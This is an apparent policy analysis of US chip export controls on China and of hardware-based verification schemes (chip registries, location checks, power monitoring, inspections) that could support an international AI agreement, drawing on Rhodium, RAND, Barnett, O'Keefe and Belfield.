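Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In its enforcement scenario, the government stops most remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium considers action against smuggling and unregulated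 rentals a precondition for either policy.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional sales | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

The stricter enforcement would double the gap in 2027, which would otherwise be sixfold. By 2030, the gap depends as much on Chinese production as on American policy. Enforcement would make it 3.4 times as large as transactional sales would if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 1.7 times as large if it grows fast. Under the formula in the previous section, these differences correspond very roughly to an extra six months and two and a half months of lead, respectively.

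By the same numbers, if American compute in 2030 is 100, Chinese firms would have 20 under transactional sales and 6 under enforcement with slower production, or 33 and 20 with faster production. Faster production adds 13 units under sales and 14 under enforcement, which suggests that Rhodium varied production independently of policy. Huang, however, argues that policy changes production.

If he is entirely right, denial makes Chinese production grow fast and sales keep it slow. The table then shows a fivefold compute gap in 2030 under either policy, and a larger one in 2027 under denial. If denial speeds up production by less than that, the 2030 gap is also larger under denial. On Rhodium's figures, then, selling does not preserve a larger gap at any point up to 2030 unless denial speeds up Chinese production by more than their range allows.

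Selling could still leave Washington better placed after 2030. Under denial, nearly all of China's 20 units would come from its own growing industry. Under transactional sales, Chinese firms would rent many of them from American companies, and Washington could cut off their access. Someone who expects the most important years of AI development to come before 2030 therefore has good reason to prefer denial, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to sell.

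The enforcement scenario also assumes that the government can enforce its rules. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November 2026 rule delays the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 per cent of China's rented compute that it actually stops. A six-month delay would therefore require the government to stop more than half of that rented compute.

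The exemption for recommender systems could make that difficult. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If officials read the exemption broadly, ByteDance could keep much of its capacity there. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

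### The H20 and the H200

Washington has already tried allowing sales, and the results give some idea of how Beijing responds. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the American limits. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the Trump administration banned the chip in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer, and that Huang agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from Nvidia's AI chip sales in China. But few customers bought the H20. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts H20 sales at about $50 million in a quarter when Nvidia's total revenue was $57 billion, and cites reports that Beijing was steering state bodies away from Nvidia.

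The H200 has about six times the H20's power. Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025. Under the January rule, Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Officials in Beijing held emergency meetings. One proposal was to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

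Washington then approved far more chips than Beijing let in. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* describes House committee licensing data showing that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that Chinese officials might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so that stockpile equaled about an eighth of the compute that the Institute for Progress estimates China had in 2026.

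Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting shipments, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the previous quarter. Huang had resigned the week before the halt, after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, a day after Trump called for his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The halt may have been a response to the scandal, so it is weak evidence on whether sales create dependence.

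Beijing's import limits let Chinese laboratories use American chips where they were hardest to replace and reserved other work for Chinese suppliers. If that arrangement lasted, selling chips to China would narrow the compute gap but create little Chinese dependence on American suppliers.

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia card that complied with the export controls. Huang is therefore right that many Chinese customers would choose Nvidia, but their government does not let them choose freely.

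The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would continue to fall, from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. The forecasts in the previous sections give different levels, probably because they count different products, but they also show a steep fall. In 2026 Washington had loosened its controls on the H200, so Beijing's import limits probably explain much of the decline forecast for that year. China does have a protected chip market, as Huang warns, but by 2026 much of that protection came from the Chinese government.

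Another common statistic exaggerates how much business Nvidia lost. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, but according to Asianet Newsable, sales to China rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over the same years. The share fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew faster.

Market share inside China also understates how much China's best laboratories rely on American chips, because it leaves out the chips they rent abroad. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that in November 2026 these laboratories still used Nvidia hardware to build their flagship models. DeepSeek was training its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If it succeeded, that would be the best evidence so far that a Chinese laboratory can train a frontier model without Nvidia.

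### Whether the controls caused China's self-reliance

The Cipher Brief accepts that export controls gave the United States time, but argues that they also promoted self-reliance because Chinese businesses had to develop their own technology. However, China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the next year. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019, and by the summer of 2022 analysts had found 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC.

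Even so, some controls began before October 2022. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, and China had lost access to EUV machines the same year. Some of the progress before 2022 may therefore have been a response to these earlier controls.

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how China's industry would have grown without them, but customers' behaviour is good evidence that controls send them to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market until the controls tightened in 2023, despite nearly a decade of state support for Chinese chips, and the large shift to domestic suppliers came only afterwards. The November 2026 rule is having a similar effect. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

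This is weaker evidence that the controls made the Chinese government invest more. China built world-leading electric-vehicle and clean-energy industries even though no foreign ban on such products forced it to. It would therefore probably have pursued an ambitious chip programme without the controls, although chips are harder to make and the government might have spent less on them.

Beijing did not relax its self-reliance programme when Washington offered the H200. This may mean that the controls were not driving the programme, or that they had already changed Beijing's plans for good. AI Central, a pseudonymous newsletter, argues that Chinese planners learned from every American reversal that Washington could withdraw access again. The episode therefore suggests that sales can no longer undo the push for self-reliance, but it does not show how much the controls contributed to it.

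A more useful test would compare AI chips with processors that American firms could still sell freely in China. If Chinese suppliers gained share much faster in AI chips, the difference would be a rough estimate of the controls' effect. The estimate would probably be too high, because it would include the effect of Beijing's own preference for AI. On the present evidence, the controls probably sped up customers' switch to Chinese chips considerably, and state investment less so.

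### Chips and the machines that make them

More customers help Huawei only if it can make more chips. Memory supply and manufacturing yields now limit its output, and even China's largest technology companies have to compete for the best domestic chips. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, a ban on Nvidia's chips raises Huawei's prices and profits more than its production. For the same reason, H200 sales would take few customers away from Huawei. Huang's argument about lost sales will be stronger when Chinese factories can expand quickly.

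Controls on chipmaking equipment affect how soon that happens. A policy that withholds chips but sells the machines to make them gives Chinese firms a market and the means to supply it. American and Dutch policy from 2022 to 2024 came close to this, since Dutch sales of lithography equipment to China doubled twice while American restrictions on chips tightened. The opposite policy, selling chips and withholding machines, best fits the aim of keeping China dependent. The Trump administration moved towards it in January 2026, when it loosened the rules on the H200 but kept most of the restrictions on equipment.

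Equipment controls, like chip controls, can backfire by protecting Chinese suppliers from competition, in this case toolmakers. But this should take longer, because advanced lithography is much harder to copy than a chip design. The measures Rhodium lists for its enforcement scenario cover only chips and rented compute. But in that scenario, the 2030 gap is 17-fold or fivefold depending on China's production, which relies heavily on equipment. To get the larger gap, Washington probably needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their machines as well. The MATCH Act would press them to do so, and it is more likely to pass now that the Senate has included it in its annual defence bill.

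### Retaliation through minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its dominance in rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and many other products, has given it even more leverage.

In December 2024, the day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It placed controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during the dispute over tariffs, and extended them in October. According to NDTV, these controls pushed Trump to retreat from triple-digit tariffs and thwarted a rule that would have restricted many more Chinese companies. This was probably the rule on companies half owned by a listed one, which the United States suspended that November.

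McGuire argued in October 2025 that the United States had escalation dominance, meaning that it could win a trade war by escalating further than China could. The truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached at the end of that month counts against this claim, because although China suspended its newest mineral controls for a year, the United States had to give up a measure it had just introduced. El Espectador's *Restricciones de EE.UU. a chips de IA presentan un dilema a Xi* describes a tacit bargain in which the United States would add no new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting critical minerals.

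The remote-access rule of November 2026 put that bargain at risk. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that China was showing patience and still had many options. Its response would depend on how much the American rules hurt Chinese companies.

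The extension left China's threat to ban critical mineral exports in place. It lasts only two months, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to US military users remain in force. If Washington adds new controls, Beijing can let the pause expire without announcing anything new. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in The Korea Times, expects Beijing to retaliate strongly against any such controls, including the MATCH Act.

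Huang's argument also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about withholding minerals. Each time it does so, other countries have more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Trump was already promoting such deals with India, Australia and Japan in November 2026. A threat that Beijing does not carry out encourages new suppliers less than an actual ban does.

Mineral retaliation therefore makes strict enforcement less likely, even if denying China chips would preserve a larger compute gap. Rhodium expects Washington to take a middle course, without committing to either withholding chips or selling them, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because influence in the White House shifts. China's pause on its rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, and its pause on gallium, germanium and antimony controls ends on 27 January. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have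 until 17 February to get their American licences, so Beijing will have to decide whether to extend the pauses before it knows how many of those licences Washington will grant.

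## Building verification while chip production is concentrated

Neither withholding chips nor selling them is certain to preserve the American advantage for long. A verification system would not depend on the advantage lasting, but governments could build one far more easily while a few companies make nearly all the world's AI chips.

### Why a few factories make the task easier

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at generations below 14 nanometres in 2023. Inspectors could count AI chips as they leave such a plant, and the manufacturer could register each one, before resellers ship them around the world. A government can also require chips to have a particular feature before they are sold, and a rule that applied only to Nvidia would cover most new compute.

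Inspectors could also estimate the number of chips from sales of high-bandwidth memory, which has three main suppliers, because every advanced AI chip needs several stacks of it. If the memory makers had sold enough stacks for a million chips and the chipmakers had registered only 900,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 100,000.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) judges new chip production considerably easier to track than chips that buyers already own. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. He also points out that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, so the concentration of production is more likely to erode gradually than to end suddenly.

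### The parts of a verification system

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared uses of compute comply with the rules, and that it has no large undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. "Large" here means thousands of chips running for several months.

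The paper proposes six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the layers were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. In practice they are not fully independent, since sensors can only be attached to data centres that are already known.

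Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how ready they are. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Part of the system | What inspectors could learn | Readiness in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Ansari |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance needs research | Ansari |
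| Consolidation in known data centres | Where to send inspectors | Most compute is already in large data centres | Barnett |
| Workload monitoring | What the chips are doing | Billing and power records usable now; metering inside chips needs research | Ansari |
| Physical inspection | Whether declared chips are present and intact | Usable now | Ansari |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Little preparation needed; effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
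| Intelligence | Hidden sites and programmes | Established practice; effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |

### Finding the chips

A registry would record each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A printed serial number is easy to swap, so a secret key inside the chip would identify it more reliably. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-centre chips since at least the H100.

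A registry's weakness is that it depends on honest reports of what happens after the sale. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed. American and Singaporean authorities had by then been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even if Huang's count was right, a foreign government would have had to take his word for it.

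Location checks would test such claims. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

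The method locates the key, so its reliability depends on how well the chip protects that key. The owner can also leave the chip disconnected. A chip that doesn't respond may be in a smuggler's warehouse, broken, or in a secure facility with no outside connection. Barnett therefore wants chips that cannot work unless their location is regularly verified. An owner who kept a chip disconnected would then lose the use of it, but whoever runs the checks would gain some power to switch chips off.

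Nvidia has a voluntary tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can report a chip's location. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI compute) outside the United States would have to use it (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The customer installs a program on its servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove cryptographically that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration (TecnoAndroid (2026), *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*).

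So far the tool covers only a small part of the stock. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 alone. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery, but it has not announced a timetable for the new requirement or penalties for customers who ignore it.

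Consolidating AI chips makes verification easier, because a few hundred large data centres are simpler to watch than thousands of small ones. In the system Barnett describes, governments would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into a monitored data centre. Until then, they could limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent compute instead.

Most compute is already in large data centres, but there can still be many chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for 17 training clusters of 16,000 chips (cited by Fernholz in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*). Military data centres are a harder problem, because governments may refuse to move those chips or even to say how many they have.

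### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how people are using them. An agreement might limit training but allow companies to keep running their existing models, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. A model's weights change constantly during training and stay fixed afterwards. A small controller on the circuit board could therefore record a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each set of weights that reaches the chip. A few thousand fingerprints that keep recurring would suggest that the chip is running finished models, while many new ones would suggest training. The fingerprints would not reveal the weights. This test is imperfect, but it does not require a new chip.

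Baker and colleagues also propose checking the operator's account against physical measurements. Power meters would give an estimate of a data centre's total computing, and the declared tasks should add up to it. To check the tasks themselves, inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces of a training run on a small cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results.

If China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, as the Institute for Progress estimates, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of them to rule out a hidden training run on 16,000. According to Ansari, no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres that cooperated, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who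 disguise their work.

Meters inside the chips could be more precise. In one design, 10,000 tiny security blocks would count computation against an allowance and take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. But Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of any on-chip mechanism of this kind. Nvidia's chips can already sign reports about their own configuration, but Ansari writes that the secure mode behind those reports did not yet support work spread across several processors, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

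Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They propose putting simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and sending the records to a data centre that both sides have checked, where they would be analysed without exposing either side's secrets. The conclusion is more robust because they deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as rapid algorithmic progress and training runs split among many small sites. Ansari's ratings suggest that most of the five years' work still lay ahead in April 2026.

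Physical inspection needs no new technology, and inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose the owner of a data centre with 10,000 registered chips has secretly removed 500 of them. If inspectors arrive without warning and look for 60 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95 per cent. If the owner has removed only 100, inspectors need to look for about 300 to have the same chance. These figures hold only if the owner has no time to bring the missing chips back, so the inspection has to be unannounced.

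### Staff and spies

A large training run needs many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. A worker in a secret military programme has much more to fear from reporting one than an employee of a cloud company does.

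The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill deals with export violations, but officials would gain experience in protecting and paying informants, which they could use in a wider verification system.

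Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres by detecting the heat of thousands of chips from above and by tracking purchases of power equipment. Outsiders sometimes find evidence too. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of several leading Chinese models and found traces of Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips. Fernholz notes that the developers might have used the chips legally in a data centre abroad. The method also works only on published weights, and a government with a secret programme would not publish them.

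### Lead times and the chips already sold

Engineers can write and distribute new firmware, the software built into a device, in a few weeks, though one to two months is more realistic. Adding a small controller to a circuit board can take a few months, and larger board changes take longer. Changing the chip itself takes more than two years. If Nvidia began designing a new on-chip meter in December 2026, it could ship the first one in 2029 at the earliest, after the planned 2028 launch of its Feynman generation.

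Even that assumes the engineers already know what to build. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Counting from the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The time it takes to replace old chips depends on how fast the stock grows. Suppose that installed compute triples every year, nobody retires a chip, and every new chip carries the mechanism. If the stock at the start is $S$, the total after $t$ years is $3^t S$, and the share of the old chips is

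$$\frac{S}{3^t S} = \frac{1}{3^t}$$

The old chips are 33 per cent of the total after one year, 11 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three. These shares depend on the assumed growth rate. If the stock only doubled each year, the old chips would still be 12.5 per cent of the total after three years.

A falling share can be falsely reassuring, because the amount of old compute is still $S$. The Institute for Progress's figure for China and Mint's estimate that China has 15 per cent of the world's AI compute together imply a world stock of about 30 million H100-equivalents. Even if governments found 99.9 per cent of it, the missing 30,000 would be nearly enough for two of the 16,000-chip training runs described earlier.

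Smugglers may already have moved far more chips than one hidden run would need. According to Fernholz, Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. The institute's estimate in H100-equivalents, given earlier, was lower, perhaps because many of the chips are weaker than an H100, but it is still large compared with the needs of one run.

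Better algorithms would make the old chips more useful. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. At a tenfold rate, after three years 16 chips could do what takes 16,000 today. By then a model like today's best would be far behind the frontier, so a country trying to win a race might not bother with it. But the old chips would matter a great deal if today's frontier models, or slightly better ones, were dangerous in themselves.

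Some old chips will fail or be scrapped, so the true number would slowly decline. Owners also replace old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but a government with a secret project might accept the extra electricity cost.

This arithmetic is a reason to introduce a modest mechanism now rather than wait for a strong one. If governments waited two years for a new chip design, the stock of chips without any mechanism would be nine times as large as today's. Firmware can also run on chips that buyers already have. Fleet Intelligence, for example, works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Some of the external devices that Baker and colleagues propose would also fit existing data centres.

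### Barnett's closing window

Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He starts from a possible agreement to ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, and identifies 15 ways it could become impractical, which he sorts into four groups.

The first group concerns hardware. Governments may lose track of existing chips or new production, or be unable to trust the monitoring. The second covers developments that make a limit on training compute less useful, such as better algorithms and training across many small sites. The third is the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett argues that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to prove every copy is gone. The fourth group is political, and includes economic dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies,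 and governments that refuse inspection.

He describes many of these developments as irreversible, but he rates only five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse. He rates six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The five involve continued algorithmic progress, new and much more efficient kinds of AI, and the development or release of dangerous models. None is a hardware problem, so even a perfect chip registry would not prevent them. It could only make it harder to assemble enough compute to take advantage of them, and that effect would shrink each year as algorithms improve.

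Barnett advises governments to act early by locating existing chips, requiring tracking in the next generation, keeping chip production concentrated, funding research on monitoring and beginning to exchange information with rivals. The United States and China, for example, could tell each other where their major AI data centres are. He admits that governments cannot identify a point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they train it.

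Barnett sees this uncertainty as a reason to act before the evidence is clear. But the argument would be equally persuasive ten years too early or after the opportunity had passed, so it is no guide to how much governments should spend. It best supports cheap measures like location software, which would also help enforce export controls. It is weaker support for forcing companies to move their chips into monitored data centres, which would be expensive even if governments never needed to restrain AI.

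### The Chip Security Act

The American measure closest to Barnett's advice is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, its main provisions would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for exported AI chips and manufacturers to report credible signs that chips had been diverted.

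The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later made it hard to maintain that tracking was infeasible.

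In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill that left the choice of method open. It allows software, firmware and hardware mechanisms as well as physical ones, including "periodic on-site audits" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for periodic audits and that the Commerce Department would have a full year to impose the requirement. Both criticisms seem fair, because predictable visits would undermine the random sampling described above, and if compute triples in a year, so does the number of chips without the mechanism.

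Remote location signals may be better than audits. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that CSET found in September that they were the cheapest option, while MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade. The Commerce Department could still settle for audits or company declarations.

The bill's chances improved after Huang's scandal, which fuelled a bipartisan push for tighter controls, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, and that its text had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed the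 final defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. If the bill becomes law with the committee's deadline intact, the tracking requirement would take effect around the end of 2027.

Officials could use the act to find diverted chips but not to disable them. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

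### Chinese chips, Chinese suspicion and the risk of domination

Verification features in American chips would not cover Chinese ones. Huawei is expected to produce just under 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is enough to matter. If 4 per cent of all new compute lacked the verification mechanism, the stock of compute without it would roughly double in three years instead of staying constant.

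China's chip production is also concentrated, mainly in SMIC and CXMT. With Beijing's consent, inspectors could register Chinese chips where they are made and fit external monitoring devices to them. If Beijing refused, other governments would have to estimate Chinese production from intelligence. Tracking American-designed chips would still reduce the amount of untracked compute, since they provide most of China's compute, but it would not be enough for an agreement.

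Beijing is unlikely to welcome tracking features in the chips it imports. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip, and cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit such features.

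A location check can work without a hidden backdoor, but a buyer has no easy way to confirm that a chip with 80 billion transistors doesn't contain one. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Researchers would need a reliable way to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design. American proposals also give Beijing reason for suspicion. Under Foster's proposal for operating licences, the licensing authority could stop a chip from working by withholding its licence, which is close to what Chinese officials fear.

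External devices are probably the best answer. They can be much simpler than an AI chip, and engineers from both countries could examine the design, choose samples at random and take them apart. The devices could send their records to the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, so neither side would have to send raw data to the other. Baker and colleagues still expect technical and security difficulties, and the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

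The objection about domination would remain even if all the technology worked. A government that can locate and disable everyone's chips could use that power to extract trade concessions or keep other countries weak. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling for this reason. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification could expose secrets and centralise power. They suggest limiting it to very large uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such shared control in detail.

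This objection applies to the Chip Security Act in a milder form. Under the act, the US government would learn where exported chips are, which could help it enforce its export controls. But China would learn nothing about the far larger stock of chips in the United States, so the act would give it no assurance about American AI development.

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to mutual inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. An AI agreement on the same model would require the United States to open its data centres to Chinese inspectors, and the Chip Security Act contains no provision to prepare for that.

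## Offering chip access in return for an international agreement

Verification can show whether a government keeps an agreement, but it doesn't give the government a reason to sign one. Access to advanced chips might give China a reason, since its own factories supply much less computing power than Chinese developers want. Researchers have drafted several agreements under which countries would get chips only if they accepted limits on dangerous AI development.

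### How the exchange would work

The United States and its allies would sell advanced chips, or computing time on them, to countries that agreed to regulate their AI developers, report large training runs and open their data centres to the kind of monitoring described in the previous section. If a country broke these rules, the suppliers would stop deliveries and close its accounts with their cloud companies.

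Today's export controls on China apply regardless of what China does about AI safety, so Beijing cannot regain access by changing its behaviour. To use the controls as an inducement, Washington would have to state the conditions under which it would lift them.

The two sides would also disagree about the form of access. The United States would prefer to rent out chips, so that it could cut off access if China broke the agreement. China would prefer to buy them, because it could lose access to rented chips in any political dispute, even if it had kept the agreement.

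### Agreements that begin with the suppliers

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an international agreement modelled on the plan in President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the agreement, since they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the terms. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from acquiring high-risk systems.

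O'Keefe would regulate models according to their dangerous capabilities, without limiting compute. Developers would test their models for such capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Models without them would be exempt, and the rest would need safeguards or face tighter restrictions. An international body would write the standards, and each government would put them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review each other. Members could expel a government that failed to comply and cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

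Many countries will never train a frontier model, so permission to do so is worth little to them. O'Keefe would offer these countries subsidised access to existing models, computing capacity to run the models, or cash. He warns that a country might collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement, so it is safer to offer benefits that the suppliers can later withdraw.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety rules and check that countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material in much the same way.

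The rules would apply to training runs above about $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold that Belfield expects to rise. The 400-billion-parameter model in the first section, at $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, would fall below it. Developers of models above the threshold would have to notify their government and assess the risks before training, and might eventually need its approval.

Belfield thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively in the agreement. These countries would have a reason to take part if they regulated their own developers, because a "compute haven" with lax rules could undercut their companies and endanger their security. They would start with a chip registry, which could work with reports from just six companies. Later they would add random audits, then security features inside the chips, and finally withhold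 chips from countries outside the agreement. The early steps would also help enforce existing export controls, so governments could take them before deciding on a treaty.

A country that lost access could regain it by complying. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to work because chips become outdated quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile. If the world's compute triples every year, a country that adds no chips for two years keeps only a ninth of its former share. It could still run its existing models, but it could no longer compete to build better ones.

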